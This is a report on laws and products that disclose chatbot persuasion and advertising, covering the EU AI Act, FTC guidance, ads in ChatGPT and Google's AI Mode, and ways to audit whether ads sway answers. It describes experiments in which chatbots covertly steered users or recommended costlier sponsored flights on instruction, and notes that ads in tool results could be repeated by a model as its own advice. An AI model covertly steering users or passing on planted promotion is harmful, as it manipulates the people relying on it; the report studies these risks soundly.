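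Wachowiak and colleagues directly measured the harm from false warnings by having their second model monitor honest assistants too. It sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of trade-offs as steering, and users took the honest assistant's good advice 8.6 percentage points less often. This drop is much smaller than the 35-point reduction in successful steering, but honest conversations may be far more common than steered ones. If both kinds of bad decision are equally harmful, these figures imply that the warnings do more good than harm only when the AI steers the user in more than about one conversation in five.

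## Do current laws and products disclose what the evidence says matters?

In experiments, warning people that somebody may have prompted a chatbot to persuade them reduced its influence, while telling them only that it was an AI barely reduced it. Lawmakers in the EU and the US have mostly focused on disclosing other facts, such as whether the user is talking to an AI and whether somebody paid for an advertisement. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode now carry labelled advertisements. OpenAI promises that the ads don't alter ChatGPT's answers, but outsiders have limited ways to check.

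| What the notice discloses | Did it reduce the AI's influence? | Where a rule or company provides it |
|---|---|---|
| The user is talking to an AI | Barely | EU AI Act |
| Somebody paid | Unclear | EU and US rules on disguised advertising, and the labels in ChatGPT and AI Mode |
| Somebody may have prompted the AI to persuade | Yes, by a quarter to a half | Partly in EU consumer law, and in advice from US regulators' staff |
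| What the AI will argue, and how | Yes, by about half | Partly in EU labels for political advertising |

### EU rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but the only Article 50 duty it wanted to postpone was a separate requirement to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content.

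The exception for obvious cases will cover many chatbots, since hardly anyone mistakes ChatGPT for a person. Article 50 also does little for people who use a writing assistant. Publishers must label some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Any such label would inform readers, not the writers whose opinions shifted in the autocomplete experiments.

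Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two conditions are met. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

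The eBook chatbot that concealed its persuasion might meet the first condition. A randomised comparison is good evidence that the concealed persuasion changed people's choices, though it is arguable whether a few caveats "appreciably impair" anyone's judgment. The chatbot would clearly not meet the harm condition, because the worst outcome was a free book that the reader didn't enjoy. This threshold is defensible, since without it the ban could cover any pushy shop assistant. But researchers can't ethically run an experiment that would give a regulator direct evidence of enough harm to meet it.

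Ordinary consumer law may be more useful here. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers by failing to identify a commercial intent that isn't apparent from the context, if this is likely to lead the average consumer to a purchase they wouldn't otherwise have made. That test doesn't require significant harm, and a persuasion effect measured against a control arm is close to the evidence it requires. The directive also bans undisclosed paid advertisements and paid rankings in search results, which would probably cover a bookshop chatbot whose top place was for sale. But the directive doesn't prescribe any wording for the disclosure, so a court might accept a small "Sponsored" mark.

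Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, comes closest to requiring disclosure of a political aim. It covers messages, normally paid ones, that are designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. Each must carry a label that identifies it as political advertising, names the sponsor and the vote or law concerned, and discloses any targeting. A campaign might pay a chatbot's operator to have it argue against basic income before a referendum, much as the chatbot did in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. The regulation would probably apply to those replies, and users would learn that someone was paying to influence the vote. But the label wouldn't have to mention which side the chatbot was on or that it had instructions to raise the subject whenever it could.

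### US rules and newer labels

The US Federal Trade Commission's 2015 policy statement treats an advertisement as deceptive if its format misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source in a way that is likely to affect their choices. The agency judges the overall impression, so a company can't rely on a label that people are unlikely to notice or understand. The policy should cover a chatbot that presents a publisher's paid recommendation as neutral advice. It is less clear how the policy applies to a bookshop whose chatbot pushes its highest-margin books, because there is no outside advertiser and customers expect a shop to sell things.

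In May 2023 Michael Atleson, an attorney at the FTC, wrote in guidance for businesses on chatbots that people should know if a commercial relationship is the reason an AI product steers them towards something. This comes close to calling for disclosure of intent, but it is staff advice and doesn't bind anyone. The FTC's advice on labels also relies on old evidence, from a recognition study it commissioned in 2014 and 2015.

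Several newer rules concern how an advertisement was made. By November 2026, some advertisements in the EU, India, China and New York had to carry an AI label (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). Google has announced that it will automatically note in its My Ad Center when an advertiser used Google's AI tools (Washenko, 2026, *AI-generated ads on Google will hopefully get disclosures soon*). A shopper can learn from these disclosures that AI generated a picture of a sofa, but not why a chatbot recommended that sofa.

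US Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI already doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, so for ChatGPT the bill would mostly turn a company policy into law.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear to adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI reported 100,000 advertisers in late October, up from 60,000 two weeks earlier, according to MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026).

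The standard advertisement in ChatGPT is a single card below the answer. According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses the ad partly by its relevance to the conversation and partly by what advertisers bid. If personalisation is on, past chats and memory can also affect the choice. OpenAI calls the cards "clearly labeled". In March, the advertising analytics firm Adthena saw the words "Sponsored by" on them, with a menu showing who had paid and why the user was seeing the card (*ChatGPT ads are live*, 2026).

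That wording is a slightly odd choice, because the FTC's staff guide to native advertising warns that readers may take "Sponsored by" to mean that a company funded some content without influencing it. Readers are probably less likely to make that mistake with a card that has its own logo, picture and link than with a newspaper article. But the eye-tracking research on native advertising found that a label at the bottom is easy to miss. The blog post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* calls the cards "barely-distinguished" from the answers.

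OpenAI reported in March that it had seen no impact on consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the advertisements. Neither result measures how often users notice the advertisements. People may leave an advertisement alone because they like it, are ignoring it or haven't seen it. Tang and colleagues' experiment with unlabelled advertisements suggests that trust is also a poor indicator of whether users notice them.

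In October 2026 OpenAI announced a second ad format, which shows several pictures from one advertiser while ChatGPT generates an image. The format was live by 10 November under the heading "Here's an ad while we create your image" (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads*). One user saw an ad for pet food although his conversation had nothing to do with dogs. These ads should be easier to recognise than a card under a long answer because they have a plainly worded heading and the screen is otherwise idle. But they disappear when the image is finished, so a researcher who asks users about them later is also testing memory.

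### What the first outside audit found

Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees advertisements on ChatGPT. For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August with Ro Encarnación, they created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. More than 127,000 conversations produced 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is fewer than three per 100 conversations.

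Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an advertisement by 0.98, so the odds were about a third lower for an account from an area where the median was $20,000 higher. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to the advertisers' targeting, the content of the conversations or something else. They found no significant link with race, but considered their sample too small to be conclusive.

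They also found that the advertisements were "clearly separated" from the text of ChatGPT's responses. This supports OpenAI's description of the layout, but it doesn't show that users notice the separation, because simulated accounts can't be surveyed. It also doesn't show that the answers are independent of the ads.

How often real users see advertisements depends on what they ask. Rijo (2026), in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries*, reports that advertisements appeared on 4.47 percent of US queries. The search marketing firm SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts and found advertisements on 25 to 30 percent of the commercial ones, according to Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*. About one in seven of those advertisements didn't fit the subject of the chat, which probably made them easier to recognise.

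### Google's AI Mode and other assistants

SE Ranking found ads about as often in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, but Google allows them closer to the answer. When it announced the format in May 2025, it told advertisers that ads could appear below AI Mode's responses or integrated into them. Users may be more likely to see a label in the middle of a reply, as readers of native advertising were, but they may also find it harder to tell where the ad ends and the advice resumes. An experiment could test this by putting the same labelled card in both positions and asking users which parts of the page someone had paid for.

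Other companies have taken different positions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes Microsoft as separating paid advertisements from its assistant's response. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant Claude free of advertisements and unsolicited product placements.

### A card beside the answer or promotion inside it

People who recognise a card as an advertisement will usually understand its purpose. The card may still influence them, but they can compare it with the answer above, which OpenAI says advertisers had no part in. In the hidden steering experiments, the chatbots wrote the promotion into the answer, so users had no separate answer to compare it with. Those experiments show that an operator could make a chatbot do this, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT or AI Mode does.

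Sponsored content within chatbot answers is plausible. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that Wu and colleagues tested 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their instructions gently favoured it. OpenAI had considered including sponsored content in answers, according to a December 2025 report in The Information, summarised in AdGuard's *ChatGPT is rolling out ads*. For instance, a request for mascara recommendations might have produced an advertisement for the beauty chain Sephora. As of May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found no publicly documented product with an open auction for placing sponsored content in generated text. That is mildly reassuring, but a private deal wouldn't appear in public documents.

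An assistant's answer can also include promotion that the assistant's owner didn't sell. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found advertisements in the results that outside tools return to AI models. A model that reads such a result could repeat the sales pitch as its own advice. OpenAI's promise about its own advertising system doesn't obviously cover these advertisements.

ChatGPT's design also leaves a smaller opening for advertisers to influence its answers. The model can't normally see the advertisements, but a user can press "Ask ChatGPT" to share one, and the model may then read the advertiser's wording. OpenAI says that advertisers don't influence the response, but Chu and Hou found that clinical-sounding claims in a product description could sway several models. An outsider could test whether an advertisement's wording changes the answer by buying differently worded advertisements for one product,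 sharing each with ChatGPT and asking the same question.

In OpenAI's launch illustration, a note under the card states that advertisements don't influence the answers. The note is helpful if true, but it could do harm if it is false or only partly true, because it gives users a reason to stop looking for a slant.

### Testing the promise of independent answers

NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't audit whether ChatGPT favours certain products without access to its training data or fine-tuning. This is mostly right for an individual user, but outsiders working together could partly test for such favouritism.

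The simplest test would compare answers with advertising on and off. Free users can turn off advertisements if they accept lower limits and fewer tools. Researchers could have volunteers ask the same shopping questions under both settings, in random order, avoiding questions that need the missing tools. They could model the test on the audit of political answers in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026). Its 160 participants asked identical questions in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Asking twice under each setting shows roughly how much the answers vary by chance.

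Detecting a small effect would require a lot of data. If ChatGPT named a brand in 20 percent of answers without advertising and 22 percent with it, an auditor would need about 6,500 independent answers under each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* includes 127,000 conversations, so collecting that many answers seems feasible, although repeated answers to one question aren't fully independent.

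This test would miss any favouritism that doesn't depend on the user's setting, such as training that favours advertisers in general. To look for that, an auditor could compare how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising. But companies often start advertising when they launch a product or get press coverage, and either could also change the answers. Randomly choosing when or where a campaign runs would solve this problem. OpenAI is already exploring experiments with advertisers that compare geographical areas to measure whether advertising increases sales, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). An auditor could use the same areas to check whether advertising also changes ChatGPT's answers.

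Even if a test found no sign that advertising influenced the answers, that result would apply only to the brands, questions and months tested. OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), and it could also change how it separates advertising from answers.

Stronger evidence would have to come from inside OpenAI, from the model's instructions, the contracts with advertisers and the training records. The measures OpenAI uses to choose between versions of a model also matter. If it preferred versions that earned more from advertising, answers could drift towards encouraging people to shop, even if no advertiser controlled them. OpenAI says it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue, and those records would show whether it does.

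Apparently nobody outside OpenAI has examined them for this purpose. OpenAI's announced partners measure sales and check whether conversations are suitable for a brand, which are services for advertisers. Regulators have some of the necessary powers. The FTC can compel companies to answer questions, and in September 2025 it ordered seven, including OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots work and make money. *Ads for Agents* raises the possibility of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to identify advertisements and the largest platforms to keep a public archive of them. An archive would show what advertisers bought, but an auditor would also need the chatbot's answers and the records behind them to find out whether the money had changed the advice.
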